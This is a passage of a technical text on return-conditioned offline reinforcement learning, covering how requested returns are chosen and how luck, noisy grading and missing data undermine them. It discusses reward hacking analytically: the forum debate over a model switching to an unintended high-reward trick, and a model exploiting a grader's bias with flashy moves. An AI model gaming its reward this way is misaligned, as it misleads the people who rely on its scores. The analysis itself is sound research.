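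In one version of the model, the transformer reads only observations and actions. The latest return-to-go then rescales and shifts the transformer's output just before the model predicts an action. Leaving returns out of the transformer's input shortens it by a third. Across nine robot datasets, this version raised the average score by about 10%, although nearly half of the total gain came from one dataset, on which the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

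It is less clear that the redundant returns hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues kept the original design and only blocked the model from using earlier returns-to-go, scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the new way of feeding in the latest return. On the puzzle game 2048, all three versions scored the same. The paper also discusses exceptions to the argument. Past rewards are useful if they reveal something that the observations don't, and they may make learning easier when two situations look almost alike but earn very different rewards.

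### Choosing the request by hand

After training, the user has to choose which level to request. A user who wants a practice opponent at a level of 40 can simply request 40. The choice is harder when the user wants the model's best performance, because the highest request won't necessarily produce it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a request that is too low may lead the model to imitate mediocre attempts, while one that is too high may take it outside the range of its training data.

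The simplest way to request a level is to set a constant by hand. For the simulated robots in the 2021 experiments, the Decision Transformer's developers requested 3,600 points for Hopper (a one-legged robot), 5,000 for Walker and 6,000 for HalfCheetah. They based the Hopper and Walker figures on the scores of expert policies, but used half the expert score for HalfCheetah because its recordings were further below expert level. For the Atari games, they requested about the best recorded return in Breakout and Pong, and up to about five times the best recorded return in other games, including Qbert and Seaquest.

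These numbers came from knowledge outside the dataset, either of what experts score or of how the model performed in trials. Without such knowledge, a constant can be badly and unpredictably wrong. On a Walker dataset that mixed expert and middling attempts, Emmons and colleagues found that a request for 100, the expert level, produced a return of about 70, while a request for 110 produced about 105. Trying only 100 would have been reasonable, but it would have greatly underestimated the model. The team tuned the request for every task and described choosing it without trial runs as an important problem for future work.

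### Using a percentile of the recorded returns

A researcher can also base the request on the data. The typical choice, according to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025), is the best recorded return. This requires no outside knowledge, but a single lucky game or recording error can determine the request. A lower percentile is safer. If the 90th percentile of the ten thousand games is 78, a thousand games scored at least that much, so one unusual game will hardly change the figure.

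A researcher who requests the 90th-percentile score is asking for weaker play than one who trains the model to imitate the top tenth of games. Suppose the 90th percentile is 78 and the games at or above it average 86. The researcher who imitates those games is aiming for a score of about 86, while the one who requests 78 is asking for play from games that ended on 78, the lowest score in the group. To match the top tenth, the second researcher has to request a higher score or train with a label that means "top tenth".

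A percentile over the whole dataset has the same problem as labels that pool easy and hard levels. The researcher can calculate a separate percentile for each starting position if each has enough games.

### Sampling the request from the model's own predictions

Lee and colleagues needed a method that worked across 41 games with very different scoring, so they had the model produce its own requests. They put the return after the observation in the sequence, which meant that the model learned to predict the return from the current position before it predicted the action. Left alone, these predictions reflect the ordinary mixture of play in the data. The team therefore tilted them towards high values:

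$$P_{\text{tilted}}(R) \;\propto\; P_\theta(R \mid \text{history}) \times \exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

$P_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest returns in the range, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tilt. The team used a range from −20 to 100 and $\kappa = 10$. At each step, the program draws a return from the tilted distribution, gives it to the model as the request, and then draws an action.

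Suppose the model predicts a return of 10 with probability 0.70, 30 with probability 0.25 and 50 with probability 0.05. After the tilt, these probabilities become about 0.20, 0.39 and 0.41. The program then usually requests 30 or 50, and it never requests a return the model gave zero probability. Because the predictions change with the position, the request falls after a serious mistake and rises after a good start, without any subtraction. With this method, the return-conditioned model outscored plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games.

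The method depends heavily on how accurately the model predicts rare high returns. If the model in the example also gave a mistaken probability of 0.001 to a return of 100, the tilt would raise that to about 0.35, and a third of the requests would be for an impossible return. Lee and colleagues reduced this danger by excluding the least likely values when they sampled. They also tried drawing 128 returns from the model's predictions and requesting the highest, which worked about as well and didn't need $\kappa$. Both forms can only seek high returns, so neither helps someone who wants play at a level of 40. The tilt also favors high returns that players got through luck, along with those they earned through skill.

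### Searching over requests with trial runs

The most direct way to choose a request is to try several and keep the one that works best. Wachi and colleagues developed a cautious version of this for tasks where some trials could do damage. Their model takes two requests, one for the reward and one for the total safety cost, a count of harm that must stay below a limit. After training the model on recorded data, they changed only the two requests.

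The search uses a *Gaussian process* to decide which pair of requests to try next. This is a statistical model that estimates the results of untried requests from the results of nearby ones that have been tried, and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The search begins with a pair known to be safe, then tries pairs whose estimated cost stays below the limit even at the pessimistic end of the uncertainty. It first picks the pairs with the most uncertain cost, to find out how far the safe region extends, and then looks for the highest reward inside that region.

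This works only if similar requests give similar results. Wachi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap between requested and achieved returns consists mainly of a small bias and a smooth random error proportional to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the length of an attempt and $n$ is the number of recorded attempts. Quadrupling the data would halve the random error, and doubling the length of attempts would quadruple it. The assumptions include that the task is nearly deterministic and that the data contain the requested level.

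The experiments are a good test of how much the request matters, because one of the comparison methods used the same kind of model and the same training settings but requested the best recorded reward and a cost equal to the limit. On the Ant-Circle task, that default request led to 2.23 times the permitted cost, while the search found requests that kept it to 0.77 times, with a slightly lower reward (0.41 instead of 0.47). On Hopper-Velocity, both methods stayed within the limit, but the search raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. Of the seven methods in the comparison, only the search stayed within the limit on all nine tasks.

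A search needs access to the real task or a good simulation, so the whole procedure is no longer purely offline. Trial runs can be expensive, and Wachi and colleagues warn that a few may still be unsafe because the guarantee is only probabilistic. The request that scores best across many noisy trials probably also had some luck, so new attempts at that request give a fairer estimate of its level.

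Even a perfect search finds only the best request for a particular model. Wachi and colleagues point out that a nearly optimal request doesn't imply a nearly optimal policy. In the earlier example with two levers, the search would correctly return a win as the best request, but the model would still pull the worse lever almost half the time.

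## What a request selects, and how luck misleads it

If a network had unlimited training data and fit the data exactly, we could calculate the policy behind any request from how often the recorded players took each action and how often the requested return followed it. These are the policies that a search over requests can choose from.

### Reweighting the recorded behaviour

Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $P(R \mid s)$ be the share of attempts passing through $s$ that got return $R$, and $P(R \mid s,a)$ the same share among attempts in which the player took action $a$ there. The probability that a player takes action $a$ and then gets $R$ can be written in two ways:

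$$\beta(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s,a) \;=\; P(R \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,R).$$

The last factor, $\pi(a \mid s,R)$, is the probability of the action among attempts that got $R$, and this is what perfect training learns. Dividing both sides by $P(R \mid s)$ gives the formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues start from:

$$\pi(a \mid s,R) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s,a)}{P(R \mid s)}.$$

The model follows the behaviour policy, but with each action's probability scaled up or down according to how often the requested return followed it.

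Suppose that in one position of the video game, 80% of players went left and 20% went right. Of those who went left, 5% finished on 90, and of those who went right, 30% did. Overall, $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 10\%$ finished on 90. A request for 90 halves the probability of going left, from 0.8 to 0.4, and triples the probability of going right, from 0.2 to 0.6. Going right is six times as likely to lead to a 90, but the model goes left 40% of the time because most players did.

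An action that no recorded player took has zero probability under every request. If the requested return followed every action equally often, the request has no effect. An action's probability also depends on how the recorded players continued after it. An excellent opening move that most players followed with poor play will get little weight under a request for 90, even if the model would have continued well.

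When returns vary continuously, the probability of any exact return is zero. Wachi and colleagues use the same formula with probability densities in place of probabilities.

### Trying for a return and acting like those who got it

When asked for a win, the trained model acts as past winners did, which can differ from trying to win. In the earlier example with two levers, past winners pulled the better lever only about half the time, so the model does the same, whereas a player trying to win would always pull it.

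This difference was central to a disagreement under Sam Marks's 2022 forum post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. Marks discussed a return-conditioned model that first learns from human attempts and then keeps training on its own. He was most interested in requesting a high percentile of the returns so far. A commenter worried about *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. If the model found such a trick once by chance, and it earned far more reward than anything before, the commenter expected the model to switch to it immediately. On this view, the model would have learned that much higher rewards exist and that its old estimate of a high return was wrong.

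Marks replied with an example in which the model has 10,000 stored attempts and the request is for the top 5%. Then 500 attempts match the request, and only one of them used the trick. A policy that always used the trick would predict the other 499 very badly, so training wouldn't produce it. He thought the commenter was imagining a model that tries to maximize its chance of getting reward $R$, whereas the real one "tries to behave similarly to past episodes which got reward R".

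The formula supports Marks on this point, since perfect training would give the trick a probability of 1 in 500 under that request. But if someone requested the trick's own enormous return, the only matching attempt would be the one that used the trick, and a perfectly trained model would copy it. Marks accepted that a sudden switch was more likely if the requests were strongly tilted towards high rewards.

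The commenter also argued that large models may plan, and that they generalize from one surprising example in ways that a count of stored attempts doesn't capture. The formula can't resolve this, because it describes a perfect fit to the data, while real networks have to extrapolate to returns that were rare in the training data. I think Marks was right about what the training objective favours, but a particular large model may still behave differently.

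### A bound on the shortfall

A model that acts like past attempts that got $R$ will itself get $R$ if the same actions lead to the same results. Brandfonbrener and colleagues turned this into a theorem about how far the achieved level can fall below the requested one. For a task of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step,

$$\text{requested level} - \text{achieved level} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

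The theorem assumes perfect training and makes three further assumptions:

- The task is nearly deterministic. Each action in each situation has one usual reward and one usual next situation, and the chance of anything else happening is at most $\epsilon$. The starting situation can still be random.
- The data cover the request. From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts got exactly the requested return.
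- The request stays consistent during the attempt, which means that it falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

The formula reflects two sources of error in the proof. The first is that something unusual may happen at any of the $H$ steps while the model is acting, reducing the return by at most $H$. This contributes $\epsilon H^2$. The rest of the error comes from the recordings. If luck can produce the requested return in a share $\epsilon$ of attempts, and only a share $\alpha$ of attempts got that return at all, then lucky attempts can make up as much as $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the examples the model imitates, or all of them when $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$.

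In a task of 10 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most $0.001 \times 12 \times 100 = 1.2$ points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps and the same values, the bound is 120 points out of a possible 100, so it promises nothing. If the task is fully deterministic then $\epsilon = 0$, and the model achieves any return that the data cover. (Coverage can still be hopelessly low in a deterministic task, which is a separate problem.)

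The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. For example, if a task has a single action that gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, a model asked for a return of 1 gets 0.1 on average, a shortfall of 0.9. The model made no mistake, since no other action was available. Luck can therefore make a model miss a request without choosing badly, although it can also cause bad choices.

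Imitating only the best attempts doesn't avoid the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for that method, with $\alpha$ now describing how well the top attempts cover the starting situations. Value-based methods don't need the task to be nearly deterministic, because they estimate the average return after an action, which includes the unlucky attempts.

The theorem limits only how far results can fall below the request. The result that Wachi and colleagues used to justify their search over requests covers errors in both directions, and it also allows continuous returns, where small variations in reward are harmless. Their tests show why both directions matter. When they requested various levels of safety cost from trained models, the actual cost was above the request on one task, well below it on another, and above or below it on a third, depending on the request.

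### Two examples of luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built one-step tasks in which luck leads the model to a bad choice. In one, action A always gives a reward of 0.9, while action B gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each action half the time, so their average reward was 0.5.

The best recorded return is 1, so a researcher might well request it. Action A was never followed by a return of 1, and the formula gives it a probability of

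$$\pi(A \mid 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.05} = 0.$$

The model always chooses B and earns 0.1 on average, far below the 0.9 that was available and below the 0.5 that plain imitation of the data would earn. If the request is 0.9 instead, the model always chooses A and earns 0.9, because only A was ever followed by 0.9 in the data.

The theorem's bound partly reflects this problem. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $H = 1$, the request for 1 has a coverage of 0.05 and a bound of 2.2, which is useless because returns can't exceed 1. The request for 0.9 has a coverage of 0.5, which lowers the bound to 0.4.

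In a second task, no request works well. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action pays 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise both pay nothing. But the good action makes up only 10% of the data. Good actions that paid 1 are $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ of the recordings, and bad actions that paid 1 are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$ as well. A request for 1 therefore makes the model choose each action half the time, and it earns

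$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

Always choosing the good action would earn 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it makes the model choose the bad action almost every time and earn about 0.11. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change these numbers. Always taking the likelier action, which worked in the two-lever example, doesn't help either, because the two actions are tied.

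Requesting 1 is still worthwhile in the second task, because the recorded players averaged only 0.18. In the first task, requesting 1 made the model perform worse than its data.

In longer tasks, luck can accumulate over many steps. Even if no single roll decides the result of a board game with dice, the games with record scores will mostly be ones with good rolls throughout. The model can copy the moves from those games, including gambles that happened to pay off, but it has no control over the dice.

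These problems were easy to miss in early tests of return conditioning. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), who studied the same failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*, pointed out that most benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, including the simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. They expect luck to matter more in tasks such as driving or holding a conversation.

### Noisy grades

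A grader who makes random errors adds luck to a task that otherwise has none. Suppose the researcher's games have no built-in score, and a person grades each one. The grade is the true quality of the play plus a random error:

$$\text{grade} = \text{quality} + \text{noise}.$$

If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, with an average noise of zero, then the average quality of the games that received grade $g$ is

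$$\text{average quality} \;=\; \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}\,(g - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average grade, $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Games graded 30 points above average are then only 15 points above average in quality, and the other 15 points are the grader's generosity.

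So if the average grade is 50 and the researcher requests 80, a perfectly trained model produces play with an average quality of 65. If the same grader marks the new games, the average grade will also be about 65, because the errors in the new grades average out to zero. The model falls short of 80 because most of the games labeled "80" were of lower quality, but the researcher might conclude that it is bad at following requests. Similarly, a request for 20 produces an average quality of 35.

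The figure of one half depends on the assumptions. It also holds for other distributions if quality and noise vary around their averages in the same way, because each then accounts for half of the extra points on average. Otherwise, the shrinkage can be larger or smaller at different grades.

Averaging the grades of several independent graders reduces the noise. With four graders whose errors each have the same variance as quality, the fraction rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and a request for 80 yields a quality of 74. But high grades become rarer, because fewer games reach them by luck. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 170 of ten thousand games will get 80 or more from a single grader, but only about 36 will get it from the average of four. More accurate labels can therefore leave less data at the top grades, so the researcher may have to request a lower grade.

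Uneven noise is more dangerous. Suppose a grader judges conventional play consistently but gives widely varying grades to eccentric play, which is worse on average. The highest grades will then go mostly to eccentric games, so a request for the top grade selects the eccentric style. Conventional play corresponds to action A in the first example, and eccentric play to action B.

A consistent bias in the grader is a different problem from luck. If a grader always gives ten extra points for flashy moves, a model can learn to make flashy moves and reliably get the grade it was asked for. Its grades will follow the requests closely even though the quality of its play doesn't.

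### Replacing the return with an average

Both examples above would be easy if each attempt were labeled with the average return of its action. In the second example, every attempt with the good action would be labeled 0.9 and every attempt with the bad action 0.1, regardless of the return that attempt actually got. A request for 0.9 would then always select the good action.

Paster and colleagues proved a general version of this. A perfectly trained model reliably achieves a requested outcome if and only if knowing the outcome of a recorded attempt gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the player's actions. A high score in a dice game doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who learns that a game ended on 90 should expect its rolls to have been better than usual. Requesting a particular strategy would meet it, because the player's strategy doesn't affect the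 dice.

ESPER sorts trajectories into groups that differ in what the player did but not in how lucky the player was. One network assigns each trajectory to a group, and a second network is trained to predict the next situation from that group. The first network is trained to make the groups useful for predicting the player's actions but useless for the second network's predictions, which pushes information about luck out of the grouping. ESPER then calculates the average return of each group and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model with these averages as labels.

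Paster and colleagues tested it on three tasks with a lot of chance:

- In a gambling task, one action always pays 1 and the other two are gambles that lose on average.
- In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the recorded games came from a policy that always played in that column, which pays off when the opponent doesn't block it.
- In a short version of the puzzle game 2048, the player wins by making a tile of value 128.

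The table gives the best average result for each method, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is the value-based method from the earlier comparisons.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four figure is doubtful because, according to the same paper's text, its average there never exceeded 0.2. ESPER did better whichever figure is right, and it also followed requests more closely. In the game 2048, changing the request could vary ESPER's win rate from 30% to 80%. Increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps brought ESPER closer to the requested levels but didn't help the Decision Transformer, as one would expect if the problem is luck rather than a shortage of examples.

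ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, which may be hard to learn in a complicated task. It also trains two networks against each other, and this training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. ESPER can group the same trajectories in many ways, so its results can vary between training runs.

A researcher who knows who played each game may be able to get some of the same benefit more simply. If each player has a stable style, the researcher can label all of a player's games with that player's average score. This averages out the luck, but it also gives a player's best and worst decisions the same label, so the labels can only separate good players from bad ones.

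### Replacing the return with a description of the future

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) criticized ESPER on two grounds in *Dichotomy of Control*. First, ESPER accounts for luck in which situation comes next, but not for luck in the reward. Second, because it labels each attempt with a single number, two very different strategies with the same average return get the same label. A request for that number then produces a mixture of the two, which may be worse than either.

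Their own method replaces the return with a learned code $z$ that describes the rest of the attempt. The code should help to predict the player's actions, but it must contain no information about chance events. They express this with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and is zero when it reveals nothing. At every step $t$ they require

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0,$$

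so that once the past and the present action are known, the code reveals nothing more about the reward or the next situation.

A simpler method would limit the total information in the code. Yang and colleagues argue that a tight limit removes information about the player's choices, so the model learns little variety, while a loose limit lets information about luck back in.

The user can't enter a code by hand, so the method needs two more learned parts. One proposes codes that are plausible from the starting situation, and the other estimates the average return for each code. The program draws many codes, picks the one with the highest estimate and gives it to the policy. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals the estimate. The proof assumes that the two conditions above hold exactly, that the recordings reflect how the environment behaves, and that every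 network has learned its part without error.

They tested the method on a version of the second example, with 1,000 recorded choices. The good action gave a reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and made up a share $p$ of the data, for values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5. Return conditioning chose the two actions equally often for every value of $p$, as did imitating only the attempts with reward 1. The new method came close to the best possible result throughout.

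In a second test, an agent crosses a frozen lake and sometimes slips sideways. The researchers made the recordings worse by replacing 30%, 50% or 70% of the actions with random ones. At 30%, the Decision Transformer and the new method did about equally well. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while the new method still performed reasonably well. This suggests that luck is more harmful when good play is rare in the data, as we would expect from the second example. On simulated robots with random disturbances, the new method generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

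Both remedies complicate the method, and simplicity was one of the main reasons to use return conditioning. They also reintroduce an estimate of average returns, which value-based methods use. In the gambling task, CQL did as well as ESPER. Neither remedy combines good parts of different attempts, and Yang and colleagues list this among the problems theirs leaves open.

### What a request for success guarantees

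Requesting 1 lowered the average from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first example but raised it from 0.18 to 0.5 in the second. A result Russo proved in 2026 explains the difference. If the label is only success or failure, and the success rate is what the researcher cares about, a perfectly trained model asked for success never does worse than the behaviour policy.

For a task with one step, this follows from the reweighting formula. Let $Q(a)$ be the success rate of action $a$, and let $V$ be the average success rate in the data. A request for success gives each action the probability $\beta(a)\,Q(a)/V$, so the new success rate is

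$$\sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{V}\,Q(a) \;=\; V + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ is the variance of the success rates across the recorded actions. A variance can't be negative, so neither can the gain. In the second example the variance is 0.0576, and the formula gives $0.18 + 0.0576/0.18 = 0.5$. With the two levers, the variance is only 0.000025, which is why the request gained so little.

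In a longer task, the relative improvement from any situation is at least $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/V^2$, which Russo calls the *action-influence*. It is large when the recorded players varied their actions and the choice greatly affected their chances. It is zero if they always took the same action, even if it was a bad one.

Russo also showed that, among all policies within a certain distance of the recorded behaviour, the request selects the one with the greatest improvement, as estimated from the situations that the recorded players visited. The action-influence sets the permitted distance, and the distance measure heavily penalizes giving much probability to actions that were rare in the data. He therefore describes conditioning on success as a conservative way to improve a policy, and when it fails, the resulting policy is almost the same as the recorded behaviour.

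Researchers can therefore check whether a request has much effect without running any new attempts. Using situations from recorded successes, they can compare the conditioned model's action probabilities with those of a model that imitates all the data. If the two are nearly the same, the request has achieved little. However, the exact link between the change in probabilities and the improvement in performance holds only for perfect training. A badly trained model's probabilities might change a lot without improving its performance, and Russo leaves open how well the check works in practice.

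The guarantee doesn't cover the first example because "the return was exactly 1" isn't a fair definition of success there. Action B returns exactly 1 more often than action A, although A earns far more on average. For returns between 0 and 1, Russo describes a fair alternative: label each attempt a success with probability equal to its return. Attempts with A then succeed 90% of the time and attempts with B 10%. When asked for success, the model chooses A with probability 0.9 and earns $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on average, instead of 0.1.

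Researchers more often define success as a return above some threshold. Russo showed the effect of the threshold using a task with 100 levers, each pulled equally often in the data. One lever pays 0.9 on average and rarely strays far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts are often close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good lever succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical poor one about 30%, which separates them better than the fair labels do. A very high threshold mostly selects for volatility. At 0.99, the good lever succeeds only about 1.5% of the time and a typical poor one about 6%, so requesting success favours the poor levers and the model does worse than its data.

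Even with a fair definition of success, the guarantee compares the model only with the recorded behaviour, not with the best possible policy. It also requires perfect training. If the recordings mix several players, the model has to see the history of the attempt, because the mixture behaves like a single policy only when that history is taken into account.

Repeating the procedure can close more of the gap. In the second example, the first request for success earns 0.5. If the model then makes new attempts and trains on those, the next request earns 0.82, and the one after that about 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9. Each round needs new attempts, so this is no longer offline learning. Progress can stop early, since an action that drops out of the attempts completely will never return.

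## Requests for levels that the data lack

Luck can make a request fail even when thousands of recorded games match it. Other requests fail because few or no games match them. Suppose most of the ten thousand games ended with scores between 30 and 65, a few hundred ended between 75 and 85, five ended above 90, and the best ended on 93. A researcher might request a score of 70, 92 or 110.

For a request of 70, the model has many training games with scores above and below that level and must interpolate between them. This works well if play changes gradually with the score, for instance if better players just make fewer mistakes. But suppose the lower scores came from cautious players and the higher ones from aggressive players. If the model picks one style at random for each game, its average score might be close to 70 even though no single game ends near 70. If it switches styles during a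 game, it might do worse than either group.

For a request of 92, the model has only five example games. It can copy those games where the same positions come up, but in other positions it has to rely on what it learned from lower-scoring games.

The training data contain no examples with a return of 110. The reweighting formula divides by the share of attempts that got the requested return, which is zero here, so the formula is undefined. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network extrapolates from the training data. It may treat 110 like 93, continue a useful trend, or play badly.

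### Requests above the best recorded return

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trained the simple network from the *RvS* experiments on recordings of simulated robots. They then requested returns of 70, 90 and 110, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best return in six of these datasets, so readers can see which requests exceeded the data. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "replay" data from all the attempts made while training it.

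| Dataset | Best recorded | Request 70 | Request 90 | Request 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 45.0 | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 42.4 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 99.5 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 98.6 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Walker, medium | 92.0 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Walker, replay | 89.9 | 41.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 |

The request for 110 was above the best recorded return in all six datasets, and it produced the lowest score in each. For HalfCheetah, all three requests were far above any return in the data, and each increase made the robot slower. Some of the differences in score are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for Hopper's replay data, but their direction is the same in all six datasets.

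On three other datasets, which also contained expert attempts, requesting 110 gave the best score. Hopper's score rose from 65 to 96 to 107 as the requested score increased. High requests don't always fail, but a researcher can't tell whether one will work on a given task without trial runs.

Theory about diffusion models, which generate images or other objects by gradually removing noise, explains why the best request is often a moderate one. In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a small labelled dataset, used it to label a much larger one, and then trained a diffusion model to generate objects with a requested reward. Their bound on the gap between the requested and the true average reward includes the reward model's error on the new objects, the diffusion model's own error, and a penalty for generating objects unlike any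 in the data. A higher target moves the output towards higher rewards but also away from the data, which makes the models less accurate.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a request for $a$ points above the data's average achieves

$$a - 0.02a^2$$

points above average, where the second term is the cost of leaving the data. A request for 10 gains 8 points and a request for 25 gains 12.5, which is the maximum. A request for 40 gains only 8 again, and a request for 50 gains nothing. The real curve depends on the task, but a stronger reward signal or a broader dataset would generally allow a higher request before performance falls.

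### Missing levels in a game without luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic task in which the recordings would need to be impractically numerous to contain every return worth requesting.

The example amounts to a game of 20 steps with two doors. The player uses the first step to choose a door. The button behind the good door gives 1 point per press, and the one behind the bad door gives half a point. The player can keep pressing until the steps run out, but can't score again after stopping. The highest possible score is therefore 19 points with the good door and 9.5 with the bad one.

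The recorded players chose each door half the time. At each step, they pressed with probability 0.1 behind the good door and 0.5 behind the bad door. Scoring 3 points takes three presses behind the good door, which has a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$, or six presses behind the bad door, which has a probability of $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$. Most players who scored 3 points had therefore chosen the bad door, so a model asked for 3 points usually chooses it too.

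The same happens for every request that the bad door can satisfy, apart from a request for 0, which leads the model to choose the good door but then stop pressing. To make the model choose the good door and keep going, the researcher has to request more than the bad door can pay. Games with such returns make up at most

$$0.5 \times 0.1^{10}$$

of the data, which is less than one in 10 billion. Each extra pair of steps makes these games about ten times rarer.

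This game is easy to learn. About one in twenty recorded players pressed the good button at least once, and each of those presses shows that the button gives a point and can be pressed again. A value-based method can infer from these single steps that pressing repeatedly is best, whereas return conditioning requires a recording of a whole game in which someone did so.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a model loses by training on limited data. If the network is able to represent the right policy, and other things are equal, the bound on the lost return is proportional to

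$$\frac{H^2}{\alpha\,N^{1/4}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $\alpha$ is the coverage. Here the coverage has to hold in every situation, and not just at the start as in the earlier theorem about luck. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If the requested return becomes ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as much data. These are worst-case figures, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues weren't sure that the dependence on $N$ is as bad as the bound suggests.

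Which returns the data cover depends on how the researcher defines the reward as well as on the recorded behavior. In one experiment, a simulated point moved around a plane with a goal in the middle, and the recordings came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. The researchers scored such walks in three ways. Return-conditioned models performed well when the reward rose gradually as the point got closer to the goal, but poorly when only the goal earned a point. Under the third scoring, each step in a ring around the goal lost a point, so walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained. Hardly any recorded walk had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one.

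### Combining parts of different attempts

In the game with two doors, someone has to get lucky many times in a row to record good play. In other tasks, the data contain every part of a good attempt, but no single attempt contains them all. *Stitching* means combining good parts of different mediocre trajectories into one better trajectory. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2023) illustrates the problem with a shortest-path search, and a small map shows the same thing.

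Suppose a traveller wants to get from home to the coast through a village, and the return is minus the distance travelled in kilometres. The data contain two journeys.

| Journey | Home to village | Village to coast | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hill, 3 km | Road, 1 km | −4 |
| Second | Bridge, 1 km | Swamp, 10 km | −11 |

The best route takes the bridge and then the road, for a return of −2. Both parts are in the data, but no request reliably leads to this route. A request for −4 sends the model over the hill. A request for −11 sends it over the bridge to the village. Subtracting the first kilometre leaves a request for −10, which sends it into the swamp. No recorded journey had a return of −2, so the data don't determine which way the model goes when −2 is requested.

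The reason is that the label on the bridge is −11, which includes the leg through the swamp. Taking the bridge was an excellent decision, but it looks terrible because the traveller later made a bad one in the village. A value-based method would evaluate the two legs separately. It would use the first journey to learn that the village is only 1 km from the coast by road, and so estimate a total of −2 for the bridge.

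A model that reads the history of the attempt can have even more trouble. Suppose someone places a model in the village after it has crossed the bridge and asks for a return of −1. A model that sees only the village will take the road, but a Decision Transformer also sees the bridge in its history, and every traveller in the data who crossed the bridge went on through the swamp.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by adding a wall to their moving-point task. Some recorded attempts began in the starting area and moved up without reaching the goal, while others began on the left and reached it. To reach the goal from the starting area, a model had to follow the first group and then switch to the second. The simple network did this almost as well as value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the upward attempts.

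When the researchers added many attempts that went right from the starting area, the simple network failed too. They concluded that in the easier test it had imitated the most common behaviour, rather than followed the request, until it reached places where the return label indicated the way to the goal.

In a related test on Hopper, Yamagata and colleagues removed increasing shares of the best trajectories and compared each trained model's return with the best return left in the data. CQL exceeded that return whenever they had removed any trajectories, but the Decision Transformer never did. This fits the example of the map, though it doesn't prove that return conditioning can never exceed its data.

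### Relabelling with a learned value function

Yamagata and colleagues' repair, QDT, changes the labels and leaves the Decision Transformer itself alone. They first train CQL on the recordings to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each situation. Then they go through each trajectory from the end to the beginning and calculate new labels:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + \max\!\left(\hat{R}_{t+1},\, V(s_{t+1})\right).$$

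The estimated value of the next situation replaces the player's recorded result from that point on only if the estimate is higher. CQL's estimates tend to be low, so the researchers assume that one above the recorded result is probably close to the truth.

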